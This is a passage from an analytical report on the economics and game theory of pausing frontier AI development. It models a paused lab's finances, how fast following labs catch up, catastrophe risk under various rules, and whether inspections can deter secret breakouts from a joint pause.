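*Invented accounts of a paused company, in billions of dollars a year. The revenue row applies to a leader-only halt. In a universal freeze, the premium does not erode and revenue stays at 70.*

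A pause raises profit for as long as the company saves more than it has lost in premium. If it saves S a year, the premium was P a year and the catch-up time is T, profit stays above its old level until

t = T × S / P

If a paused company cancels all its research compute, its profit stays above the pre-pause level for 9.6 months, and its total earnings since the start of the pause stay ahead of what it would have earned at that level for two and a half years. If it can cancel only 30 percent of its compute bill, profit drops below the pre-pause level after about four months. A six-month pause would still leave it $1.6 billion better off, but half its premium would be gone when it started training again.

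The result depends heavily on contracts, and some of Anthropic's are easier to leave than others. Tully counts $630 billion of infrastructure deals in the October prospectus, of which 70 percent by value are non-cancellable. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes a contract with SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month that either side can end with 90 days' notice. According to Rijo, Anthropic also spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. If Anthropic had paused in late 2026, it could have let those commitments lapse fairly soon. It will have less freedom later because it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity.

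Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases had also grown, reaching $895.4 billion by November. Sacra reports that $447.5 billion falls due before 2031, including $69.8 billion in the twelve months after September 2026. After those twelve months, the payments due before 2031 average about $116 billion a year. If the invented company had the same bills and could cancel none of them, it would lose about $40 billion in the first year of a pause and $104 billion in the second. Anthropic's $146.6 billion of cash, investments and credit, plus the $81.3 billion from the share sale, would run out late in the third year. If the company could cancel 30 percent of the bills, the money would last about four years.

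These commitments would also strain a company that never paused but grew too slowly. A pause would worsen the strain by removing the main source of the growth the company was counting on. Anthropic's sales had just grown by 47 percent in three months, so constant revenue is a poor measure of what it would have given up by pausing.

The paused company could rent out its spare chips. Compute was scarce in late 2026, and the prospectus quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes the market for it as "intensely competitive." In a leader-only halt, though, the most likely renters are the rivals trying to catch up. In a universal freeze, every leader would have research chips to spare at once, and rents would probably fall.

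Companies that lose money are less free to pause. OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Stopping research might reduce its losses at first, but the company would need new money from investors who had been paying for growth.

Anthropic's shareholders could not easily force it to resume training. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its mission of developing AI responsibly. A trust with no financial stake can elect most of the directors, and the founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes on other matters. Financial pressure to resume would come mainly from the company's bills and the price at which it could raise more money to pay them.

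### What could keep customers paying

The invented company loses its whole premium as soon as followers catch up. Nagle and Yue's results suggest that real customers are slower to leave. Lambert also finds that customers switch models less than most coverage implies, since many companies set one up and never replace it. A real company could therefore keep some of its premium even after followers match its capability.

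Anthropic's customers are mostly free to leave, though. Usage-based charges bring in 79 percent of its revenue, and at the end of September it had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue still to be earned, less than three months of sales. Its five largest customers account for about a quarter of revenue, and buyers that large have good reason to test alternatives. Sacra notes that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as new releases change which model is better. The legal software company Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market.

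American companies have an advantage over Chinese ones in trust and security, but open weights weaken it. Customers who would never send data to China can use Kimi K3 through Fireworks, an American company that runs it on servers in the United States and keeps no data. The makers of the coding tool Cursor built their own model, Composer 2.5, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Leaders can also lose trust. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data-retention rules among Anthropic's problems in the third quarter.

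A company's advantage in services may last longer than its lead in capability. Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees, and to replace it, the firm would have to change software, security checks and training as well as the model. In his newsletter, Interconnects, Lambert expects the leading labs to become an oligopoly like today's cloud companies, selling integrated products that are very hard to copy. He also expects the open-model economy to be larger overall, with its profits spread over many firms. Some of the software around the models is also becoming free. In July, for example, SpaceXAI released the code behind its coding agent.

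Scarce computing capacity protects a leader from open-weight rivals because their models are free to download but not to run. Ji and Pedone (2026), in *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, quote an analyst who said K3 needs Nvidia systems that cost $4 million to $6 million per rack, too expensive for an ordinary company to buy. Customers can rent access from a host instead, but hosts that can't get enough chips have no reason to cut prices as far as they could.

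A paused leader would have plenty of chips because it could use its research compute to serve customers. For the hypothetical company, this would more than triple the compute available to customers. If it sold twice as much in the second year at the followers' prices, its revenue would return to $70 billion and its profit to $7 billion, even without canceling any spending. The company could then afford a pause as long as demand for existing capability kept growing and its costs didn't rise.

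Demand for existing capability may well grow for years, since most corporate work doesn't need the smartest model. But followers can meet that demand too. An AI investor told Axios that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of companies' queries and leave perhaps 5 percent to OpenAI or Anthropic. Growing demand could replace a paused company's lost revenue without restoring its premium.

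Followers might also stop giving their models away. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used Hugging Face data to estimate what developers gain from openness, and found that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the costs. Developers must be counting on later rewards. Chinese followers can hardly finance free models from current sales. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025, against revenue of $27 million. If a leader's pause put such a company ahead, it might keep its next model closed and charge for it. But the weights it had already released would stay free and would still limit what the paused leader could charge for the same work.

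## Models of how long a halted leader stays ahead

How much a leader loses in sales or security by pausing depends on how fast its followers catch up. Gan's mathematical model splits a follower's progress into diffusion and the follower's own research.

The follower's own research adds *a* points of capability a month, whatever the leader does. Diffusion adds more in proportion to the gap, since each month the follower picks up a share *d* of what the leader has and it lacks. If the gap is G, the follower's monthly progress is

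a + d·G

After a halt, diffusion shrinks along with the gap.

### The catch-up formula

If the gap is G₀ when the leader halts, then t months later it is

G(t) = (G₀ + a/d) · e^(−d·t) − a/d

Setting this to zero gives the catch-up time:

T = ln(1 + u) / d, where u = d·G₀ / a

Here u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. To compare T with the lag, Gan assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. Both sides were then moving at a + d·G₀ points a month, so the lag is G₀ / (a + d·G₀) months, and

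T / lag = (1 + u) · ln(1 + u) / u

This ratio equals 1 for a follower that learns nothing from the leader, and it rises without limit as u grows. A catch-up time much longer than the lag therefore implies that the follower depends heavily on diffusion.

With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months, the ratio is 2, so u is about 3.9 and d is about 0.13. In the invented example, the follower was 12 points behind and gaining 2 points a month. About 0.4 of those 2 points would come from its own research and 1.6 from diffusion.

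| Months since the halt | Gap in points | Share of the gap closed | Follower's progress per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 41% | 1.3 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 69% | 0.9 |
| 9 | 1.5 | 88% | 0.6 |
| 12 | 0 | 100% | 0.4 |

*The invented example with Gan's formula, a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time.*

The follower closes 69 percent of the gap in the first six months and needs six more for the rest, because by then it has little left to learn from the leader and has to rely on its own slow research. A nervous government that extrapolated from the first three months would expect the follower to catch up in the eighth month and might end the pause far too early.

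Gan's full model adds acceleration. It runs from when AI can automate the engineering side of AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. Compute doubles every six months, but research has diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. More capable models also speed up research, and by the end the same compute produces progress ten times as fast as at the start. These additions barely change the result. To match a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, diffusion has to close 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supply 81 percent of the follower's initial progress, compared with 80 percent in the simple version.

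### Slowing down without stopping

Suppose the leader keeps advancing at a slower pace of v points a month. The gap then moves toward a resting level of

(v − a) / d

If v is at least as large as a, the follower never overtakes the leader. If v is smaller, the follower eventually overtakes unless the leader reaches the end of the period first.

In the example, the threshold is 0.4 points a month, a fifth of the leader's former pace. Under Gan's assumptions, a leader that halved its pace to 1 point a month would still be 6 points ahead after a year, and the gap would settle at about 4.5 points. If it slowed to 0.2 points a month, the follower would pass it after 16 months.

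A slowdown shrinks the leader's lead even if the leader never loses first place. With a gap of 4.5 points, a leader that then had to halt completely would stay ahead for less than seven months instead of 12. Slowing down now therefore reduces how long the leader could fully pause at a more dangerous stage without being overtaken.

In the full model, the leader could cut capability research from 50 percent of its compute to 0.86 percent and stay ahead indefinitely. The threshold is low because the follower's research is slow and because diminishing returns mean that deep cuts slow the leader less than their size suggests. But a leader close to the threshold has no margin for error. At 0.85 percent, the leader would take 47 months to finish instead of 18, and the follower would catch up just as the leader finished. At 0.5 percent, the follower would overtake the leader after about 20 months.

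### Where the 12 months come from

The figure comes from *How to pace the US frontier*, which the AI Futures Project published on August 5, 2026. The post gives no calculation for it or for the estimate that China lags by four to eight months. The group calls its proposals tentative in the subtitle and says it spent most of a week on them. The estimate is an informed guess by professional AI forecasters, and Gan presents it as a scenario input.

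Gan fitted the diffusion share to this guess, so the 81 percent is no more certain than the guess. The figure is also sensitive to the inputs. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag implies a diffusion share of 94 percent and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent. If the lag stays at six months, a catch-up time of nine months implies 58 percent and a catch-up time of 18 months implies 94 percent.

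There is little direct evidence of how much Chinese labs have gained from distillation. Axios reported that the distillation Anthropic alleges involved millions of exchanges with American models, but that number doesn't measure the labs' gains. Distillation might explain scaling01's observation that Chinese labs, despite having less compute, had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since the second half of 2025. But scaling01 also listed other explanations, including that catching up is easier than leading and that the comparison covered only the two fastest-rising Chinese labs.

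Kimi K3 gave skeptics some support. Anastasios Angelopoulos, the chief executive of Arena, told The Information that the model challenged the perception that Chinese open models advance simply by learning from the best American ones. Mowshowitz judged that distillation from Claude clearly contributed to K3 but was "nothing close to the whole story." Moonshot, K3's developer, says changes in design, training and data made the model about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning compute into capability.

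But these remarks are mostly about distillation, which is only one form of diffusion. A follower could distill very little and still depend on the leader for most of its ideas. In *America First*, mtslive proposes measuring how much of each new foreign model derives from the public capabilities of American ones.

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (Raman, Fang and Chen, 2026) bears on the assumption that progress is proportional to the gap. It uses scores from Arena, a public ranking, in eight categories, such as coding and creative writing, from March 2024 to September 2026. For the 12 developers with enough releases, it compares each developer's distance from its best rival with the improvement in its next model. A gap 10 points larger was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. At first sight, this is the pattern diffusion would produce.

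Developers' tendency to catch up fastest where they trail most may have a cause other than diffusion. Raman and colleagues separated a developer's own weakness from its rival's strength and found that developers caught up mainly where they were weak, rather than where rivals were unusually strong. If diffusion explained the pattern, a stronger rival should speed catch-up as much as a weaker starting point does, because both widen the gap. Developers may instead find it easier to improve in their worst subjects. In that case a follower's progress would still slow as it improved, but halting the leader would do less to slow it. The study is only a weak test of diffusion, though, because its main analysis compares developers within the same category and quarter, when they face much the same frontier, and includes American companies as well as Chinese ones.

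### A follower that relies on its own research

The diffusion share is so uncertain that its effect on the catch-up time matters more than any single estimate. Gan varies the share while holding the lag at six months and the follower's initial speed constant, so a lower share means the follower's own research is faster.

| Progress from diffusion at the start | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Compute needed for that speed, relative to the leader's | Catch-up time in months |
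|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 |
| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 |
| 0% | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 |

*Gan's full model with a six-month lag. The compute column follows from the assumption that research speed grows with the square root of compute. In the last row, the follower moves faster than the leader did six months earlier.*

A follower with half the leader's compute and no diffusion has what the leader had six months earlier, so it needs six months to repeat the leader's last six months of progress. With equal compute, it needs 4.4 months, which is shorter than the six-month lag.

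The compute column offers a rough check on the calibration, which treats the follower as if it did research with 1.7 percent of the leader's compute. That share looks low. Epoch AI's analysis of labs with little compute put their compute at a tenth of the leaders', and at that level the catch-up time would be between eight and nine months. But a follower's research may be slower than its compute suggests, for instance because it has fewer experienced researchers.

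Other evidence suggests that a year may be too short. scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would take up to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, but assumed that American companies would keep advancing, so a halt could make the wait longer. A range of eight months to a little over a year seems reasonable for a six-month lag, and most of it is below the AI Futures Project's figure.

Theft could make any such estimate irrelevant. Gan models diffusion as a steady flow, but a follower that stole the leader's trained parameters would close the gap in a day. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from able to keep out a determined state. Its conclusion favors pausing: if the leader races ahead, China could obtain superhuman AI right after the United States does, whereas slowing down while improving security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it matters.

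### Holding the follower back

A leader can lengthen the time a follower needs to catch up by slowing the follower's research, for example with export controls on chips, or by reducing diffusion through better security. A small percentage cut in the follower's research adds time in proportion to the lag, while the same cut in diffusion adds time in proportion to the catch-up time minus the lag. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, a 10 percent cut in either adds about 0.6 months.

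With a lag of eight months and the same catch-up time, cutting research by 10 percent adds about twice as much time as cutting diffusion by 10 percent, but with a lag of four months the reverse is true. The AI Futures Project's range for the lag therefore doesn't settle whether the same percentage cut adds more time when it comes from restricting chips or from protecting secrets. Gan does not model the cost of either.

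Larger interventions still delay catch-up by only months. In the full model, halving diffusion raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter raises it to 13.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity raises it to 13.3. In the simple example, a leader that could end all diffusion on the day it halted would stay ahead for about 30 months, but a leader cannot recall papers it has published or weights others have downloaded.

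### When domestic rules raise the global risk

Gan also estimates the risk of catastrophe, meaning a disastrous failure or loss of control of AI. Part of the risk builds up with each month that a dangerous system is in use, and part with each step up in capability. Safety research reduces both. The estimates start from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe if a single leader develops at full speed, a figure the AI Futures Project offered as an example. The comparisons between policies are therefore more informative than the percentages.

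In Gan's model, two rules reduce the leader's own risk if no one else is racing. A risk ceiling, which slows development just enough to keep the monthly danger below a limit, reduces it from 75 to 65 percent. A rule that lets companies use only older models for AI research reduces it to 68 percent. When Gan adds a follower that races throughout, both rules increase the global risk, which is 80 percent without any rule. The ceiling raises it to 97 percent and the older-models rule to 87 percent.

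Both rules slow the leader most near the end, when systems are most powerful. At full speed, the second half of the capability scale takes three of the 18 months but accounts for three-quarters of the danger. If the leader spends longer on that half, the follower has time to catch up, and two countries then operate extremely dangerous systems instead of one. Under the ceiling, the chance that the follower causes the catastrophe rises from 13 to 47 percent.

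Rules that spread the delay more evenly do better. If the leader must limit capability research to 5 percent of its compute, spend 25 percent on safety and use the rest for customers, the global risk falls to 41 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with its research compute moved to safety, lowers the risk to 29 percent. If the leader uses that compute to serve customers instead, the risk is 71 percent, so in this model most of a pause's benefit comes from the safety research done during it.

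Gan's result for the ceiling weighs against the AI Futures Project's view that a risk limit is the best form of regulation because it slows development late, when extra time is worth most. But the group would set its limit at a level the United States could meet while staying ahead, and would relax it if China sped up. Gan's ceiling is less flexible, so the comparison is a stronger argument against a rigid ceiling than against the group's proposal.

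The result also depends on how the race ends. Gan assumes that the danger from both countries stops when the first reaches the top of the scale, perhaps because the winner intervenes against the other. If each country instead continues to the top and remains dangerous until it gets there, the risk is 99 percent with no rule, 99 percent with the ceiling and 97 percent with the older-models rule. The rules no longer raise the risk, but they hardly reduce it. The leader's 12-month pause becomes much less useful, leaving a risk of 94 percent.

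### Restarting after the follower has passed

A leader that loses first place during a pause may be able to regain it. In the simple example, if the leader halts for 18 months, the follower catches up after 12 and then gains only 0.4 points a month, because it has no one ahead to learn from. By month 18 the follower is 2.4 points ahead. If the leader restarts at its old pace of 2 points a month, it regains first place in about a month and a half. After a five-year halt, the leader would be almost 20 points behind and would need about a year.

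The outcome and the catch-up time both depend on how fast the follower can advance alone. If all the follower's progress came from its own research, it would catch up after six months and be 24 points ahead by month 18. A leader that restarted at the follower's pace would never recover. Evidence that a follower would take a long time to catch up is therefore also evidence that the leader could recover afterward.

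In one example from Gan's full model, both countries agree to pause for 36 months, but the follower secretly continues from the first day. The follower passes the paused leader after a year. The leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first, in month 39.6. Its compute has doubled every six months during the pause, so it restarts with 64 times as much and does research eight times as fast. At equal capability, the follower's own research runs at 13 percent of the leader's pace.

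| Length of the pause in months | Compute at the restart, relative to the start | Months from the restart to the top of the scale | Delay compared with never pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 18.0 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 11.2 | 5.2 |
| 24 | 16 | 6.5 | 12.5 |
| 36 | 64 | 3.6 | 21.6 |

*The leader's path under Gan's assumptions, if it pauses at the start of the period and then develops at full speed.*

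The table also supports an older argument against pausing, often called compute overhang, which holds that a pause leads to a sudden jump in capabilities because chips accumulate while nobody may use them to train stronger models, and then everyone uses them at once. Under Gan's assumptions, a 12-month pause delays the end of the 18-month period by only about five months, and after a 36-month pause the same progress takes less than four months.

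The AI Futures Project shares this worry about international agreements. It calls the unused compute "dry tinder" that could cause a very fast takeoff once an agreement dissolved, but it considers the problem less important for a pause by one country, which would be shorter. AI 2040: Plan A is the project's scenario for an agreement between the United States and China. A reader commenting on its announcement says the plan lets compute grow while deliberately holding back algorithms, so an easy breakthrough in methods would have a much larger effect than if algorithms had kept advancing and data center construction had slowed.

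A leader that fears being overtaken can thus take comfort in the same stock of chips that alarms anyone who fears a sudden jump in capability. Gan's figures are little help in judging how dangerous the jump would be. The model assigns the same risk to each step up in capability whether the step takes a month or a day, and faster progress leaves fewer months in which dangerous systems are in use. The main drawback of speed in the model is that researchers learn less about safety along the way. If people also need time at each level to notice problems and respond, the model understates the danger of a fast restart.

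Freezing the supply of chips for both countries would remove most of the jump without taking away the leader's relative advantage. Another commenter on Plan A similarly prefers heavy restrictions on compute, with algorithms left to progress slowly. If only the leader stopped adding chips, its advantage would shrink. That could happen if the leader halted alone, because investors might not pay for new data centers at a company whose best product was losing its premium. Gan assumes that compute grows at the same rate whatever happens, but acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest. On the other hand, the model assumes that the former leader learns nothing from the follower after falling behind, when in reality it could copy its rival's methods, especially if the rival published its weights.

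A pause could also harm a leader that eventually finishes first. In the 36-month example, the follower has the most capable AI in the world for about two years before the leader restarts. If the follower could use that lead to gain a lasting military or economic advantage, the leader would recover too late to prevent it.

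## Game theory of mutual restraint between rivals

Catch-up time limits how long a leader can halt alone. Whether two rivals can halt together depends on what each would gain by cheating on the other. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, reduces this to a table in which each rival either pauses or advances. Gan uses these payoffs for a leading and a following country:

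| | Follower pauses | Follower advances |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
| Leader advances | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

*The leader's payoff comes first in each pair.*

A country facing this table does better by advancing, whatever its rival does. It gets 3.2 instead of 2.5 if the rival pauses, and 1.0 instead of 0.6 if the rival advances. Both therefore advance and get 1.0, although both would have got 2.5 by pausing, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. The 3.2 is the payoff for a successful breakout, in which one party to a pause resumes training to gain a lead.

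In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side does better in a joint pause than by advancing while the other pauses. Each would pause if it were sure the other would too, but would advance if it expected the other to advance. Joint pausing and joint racing are both equilibria, because in either case neither side can gain by changing course alone. Countries in a stag hunt mainly need reassurance, while countries in a prisoner's dilemma need a way to make cheating unprofitable.

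AI leaders' public statements are consistent with either game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, and that Amodei said he would prefer that. Both men thus rank a joint pause above a joint race, as players do in both games. The games differ in whether a leader would keep training if its rivals had stopped and could not see it doing so, and neither answer covers that case.

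### When a breakout pays

Gan calculates the four payoffs from a few assumptions. Each country values survival at 1 and full strategic control at 4. A country that advances alone gets all the control; otherwise each gets half. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy everything of value, and its probability is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. A joint pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5 to each country, and advancing alone is worth 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

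If the risk from one country advancing alone were 36 percent instead of 20, a breakout would be worth only 2.4 and the game would become a stag hunt. So a government that thinks the danger comes mainly from two countries racing is likely to see a prisoner's dilemma, while one that thinks very powerful AI is dangerous whoever builds it may see a stag hunt.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, take the second view of a race to superintelligence. In their example, losing control of AI and facing a decisive Chinese military advantage are equally bad for the United States, so a race that is likely to end in loss of control offers no protection. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion: if the winner gains a large enough advantage, players race no matter how large the shared disaster would be. A country that expects its rival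 to build the dangerous system anyway expects the disaster whether or not it joins in, so the size of the disaster gives it little reason to hold back. The disagreement is partly about how much one country's restraint reduces the risk for both.

The gap between the rivals also matters. In Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a country that races has a better chance of building superintelligence first, but if it wins, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control. A country that pauses avoids that risk and may still win later. The paper gives formulas for how bad a loss of control must be before each country prefers to pause. They yield the following thresholds if the winner takes everything and capability largely decides who wins:

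| | Level rivals | Leader with an 88% chance of winning | Follower with a 12% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses if the rival pauses | 1.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Pauses even if the rival races | 8.9 | 1.4 | 16.4 |

*The cost of losing control, as a multiple of the value of winning safely, above which a country pauses. The chances of winning apply when both countries make the same choice.*

Suppose both countries put the cost at 1.5. A leader that is well ahead would pause even if the follower raced. Once the follower has caught up, the leader would race too, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. This is because when rivals are close, a short sprint is enough to take first place, so cheating brings a larger gain and waiting becomes more dangerous.

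One result in the same table helps the case for a pause. A follower that is far behind joins a pause only if the cost exceeds 3.6, because pausing would leave it little chance of winning, whereas a level rival's threshold is 1.6. As the follower catches up, the leader therefore becomes less willing to pause and the follower more willing. At a cost of 3, level rivals are in a stag hunt and could pause together, but these two unequal rivals could not. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments' estimates of the cost are rising, and cite expert statements, opinion polls and new safety institutes. Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it can be done safely.

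### Close races and what rivals know

Older models ask how careful the racers are, taking the race itself for granted. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AI first, and its safety level is the probability that this goes well. Enmity measures how bad a rival's success would be, from 0 (no loss at all) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). If the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses

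safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity, a lead of 0.6 gives a 40 percent chance of disaster and a lead of 0.3 gives 70 percent. A leader that lets its advantage shrink will therefore take more risks if the race resumes.

In this model, the race is more dangerous when teams know more about capabilities. Suppose two teams have full enmity, and the range of possible capabilities is twice what a team could gain by dropping all precautions. The formulas then give no risk of disaster if neither team knows any capabilities, including its own. The risk is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability and 42 percent if each knows both, because teams cut corners when they find they are close. With five teams and full knowledge, the risk rises to 67 percent.

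Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, so that the team with the best score doesn't always win. Public knowledge is then more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are decisive. Otherwise it helps on balance, because rivals that learn they are far apart compete less. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager cite the 1950s missile race, in which the United States built up rapidly because it believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

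A little experimental evidence suggests that people take more risks when a rival does. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between a safe step and a faster, unsafe one. In the fullest analysis of 338 participants, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 1.8 times as high after the opponent had made one. People who were behind also tended to take more risks, though this result was statistically fragile. Neither preregistered hypothesis was supported, and these patterns come from exploratory analysis. An unsafe choice also endangered only the person who made it, so the experiment did not model a shared catastrophe.

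### The price of deterring a breakout

Gan uses an agreement game to test whether inspections can overcome the prisoner's dilemma. The leader proposes a level of monitoring, and the follower accepts or refuses. If the follower accepts, both pay for the monitoring and then choose whether to pause or secretly advance. Inspectors discover a secret program at random, at an average rate of *m* findings a month. The response window is the time a country has to detect a breakout and resume work before it loses its position. If inspectors find the program within that window, the other country resumes work and both get the racing payoff of 1.0. If they find it later, the cheater gets 3.2.

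A breakout stops being attractive when the chance of timely detection reaches 32 percent, since 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is about 2.5, the payoff from complying. With a response window of *w* months, the chance of timely detection is 1 − e^(−m·w), so deterrence requires

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0) / (2.5 − 1.0)] / w = 0.383 / w

Cooperation gives each country a payoff 1.5 higher than racing does, and each unit of *m* lowers that payoff by 27, so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.056 findings a month. With a window of 6.89 months, this is also the minimum needed to prevent cheating. If the window is shorter, the monitoring needed to prevent cheating lowers each country's payoff by more than cooperation raises it.

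If the follower breaks out, the response window is the time it needs to reach the frozen frontier. This window shrinks during a joint pause because both countries keep adding chips. In Gan's calibration, a follower that broke out after two years would do its own research four times as fast as one that broke out on the first day. Diffusion doesn't speed up in the same way, so the window shrinks by about half rather than three-quarters.

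| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

*Gan's example. Racing pays 1.0, so both countries prefer the agreement until month 18.9.*

An inspection system that is fast enough at the start can therefore become too slow later, even if its speed doesn't change. If inspectors took ten months to find a program launched on the first day, the leader would have two months to spare. With a program launched a year later, the follower would have caught up before inspectors found it.

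The agreement is vulnerable even during the first 18.9 months. Minimum monitoring makes cheating unprofitable on average, but 68 percent of breakouts would still succeed. To cut that to 10 percent at the start of the pause, the countries would need monitoring that produces 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what either would pay for. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium throughout, so an agreement is possible in the game, but the countries might not reach one.

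The date when cooperation ends depends on payoffs that Gan made up, and Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values given to survival and control. If control were worth 6 instead of 4, the critical window would rise to 8.6 months and cooperation would end after about a year. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend cooperation to month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out an agreement from the start. If a country needed two months to restart its program after a finding, cooperation would end at month 10.9.

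The result also depends on the assumed risks. Gan's separate simulation of AI development gives a 2.3 percent chance of catastrophe with a 36-month joint pause and 80 percent with a race. With those figures in the game, a leader that discovered a breakout early in the pause would rather let the follower win than join the race. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. The leader's threat to race becomes credible after 6.1 months, once safety research has made a race less dangerous, and the agreement then holds only until month 10.4. Regardless of the payoffs, the follower's response window shrinks as long as both countries add chips and can use them for research. How much time that leaves for an agreement is unknown.

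### Near-equal rivals and shared safety research

An agreement is harder to sustain when the follower has more compute of its own. If it had as much as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline monitoring cost, the two could not start an agreement, but they could if monitoring cost half as much.

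When the two countries have equal capability, whichever breaks out of an agreement takes the lead at once, so an agreement can work only if a small lead gives little advantage. If a breakout had to gain the equivalent of 12 months of full-speed progress to be decisive, cooperation would last until month 12.4, but if six months' worth were enough, cooperation would never begin. Catch-up before a pause can therefore undermine the pause, and a leader that waits to negotiate until its rivals are level will need much better inspections.

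Unequal bargaining power also shortens cooperation. If the leader expected to win 55 percent of control in an open race, the follower would gain less from the agreement and be more tempted to cheat, so cooperation would end at month 10.8 instead of 18.9.

The countries could extend the agreement by committing to equal amounts of safety research. In Gan's simulation, a follower that matched the leader's safety work would cut the risk during and after a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, this reduction raises the payoff for cooperating from 2.5 to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.4 months, so cooperation lasts until month 25.5. The gain would disappear if verifying the safety research raised monitoring costs by more than 27 percent.

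### Keeping pace with safety research

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a treaty or regulator forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, also between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the frontier stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Pacing means advancing along the threshold at speed *g*, so it is closer to the slowdown Amodei proposed than to a frontier pause.

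A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The firms weigh the profit from racing against λ, the rate at which disaster strikes if they race. (Where the danger grows with distance from the threshold, λ is an equivalent constant rate.)

- If λ is less than (1 − g)(α − β), permanent pacing is impossible, because the extra profit from racing outweighs the danger even when both firms race.
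- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, pacing and racing are both equilibria, much as in a stag hunt.
- If λ is greater than (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't, because a firm would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

In an invented example, α = 0.6 and β = 0.3 a year, and safety research moves at half of full speed. Firms can then sustain pacing if racing carries at least a 14 percent yearly chance of disaster, and racing stops being an equilibrium above 26 percent. Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain in this model, because firms give up less by waiting for it. At 80 percent of full speed, the two thresholds fall to 6 and 11 percent.

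If one firm starts ahead, the pacing equilibrium can require it to slow down while the other races to catch up. Both then keep pace with safety research. The leader accepts this because it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. In one of the paper's examples, the follower will never slow down, so the leader keeps racing because waiting would earn it 1.5 percent less.

Detection matters because a firm can hide a model until deployment. If a rival takes time *L* to notice new capabilities, a cheating firm can secretly build a lead of *L* × (1 − g). The rival can race once it finds out, but both firms then move at the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead permanently. When the risk is in the middle range, pacing is therefore stable only if *L* is short enough.

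| Yearly chance of disaster when racing | Longest detection delay in months |
|---|---|
| 15% | 4 |
| 16% | 8 |
| 18% | 17 |
| 22% | 45 |

*The invented example, with constant risk above the threshold and future profits discounted at a rate of 0.4 a year. Below 14 percent no delay is short enough. Above 26 percent pacing survives any delay.*

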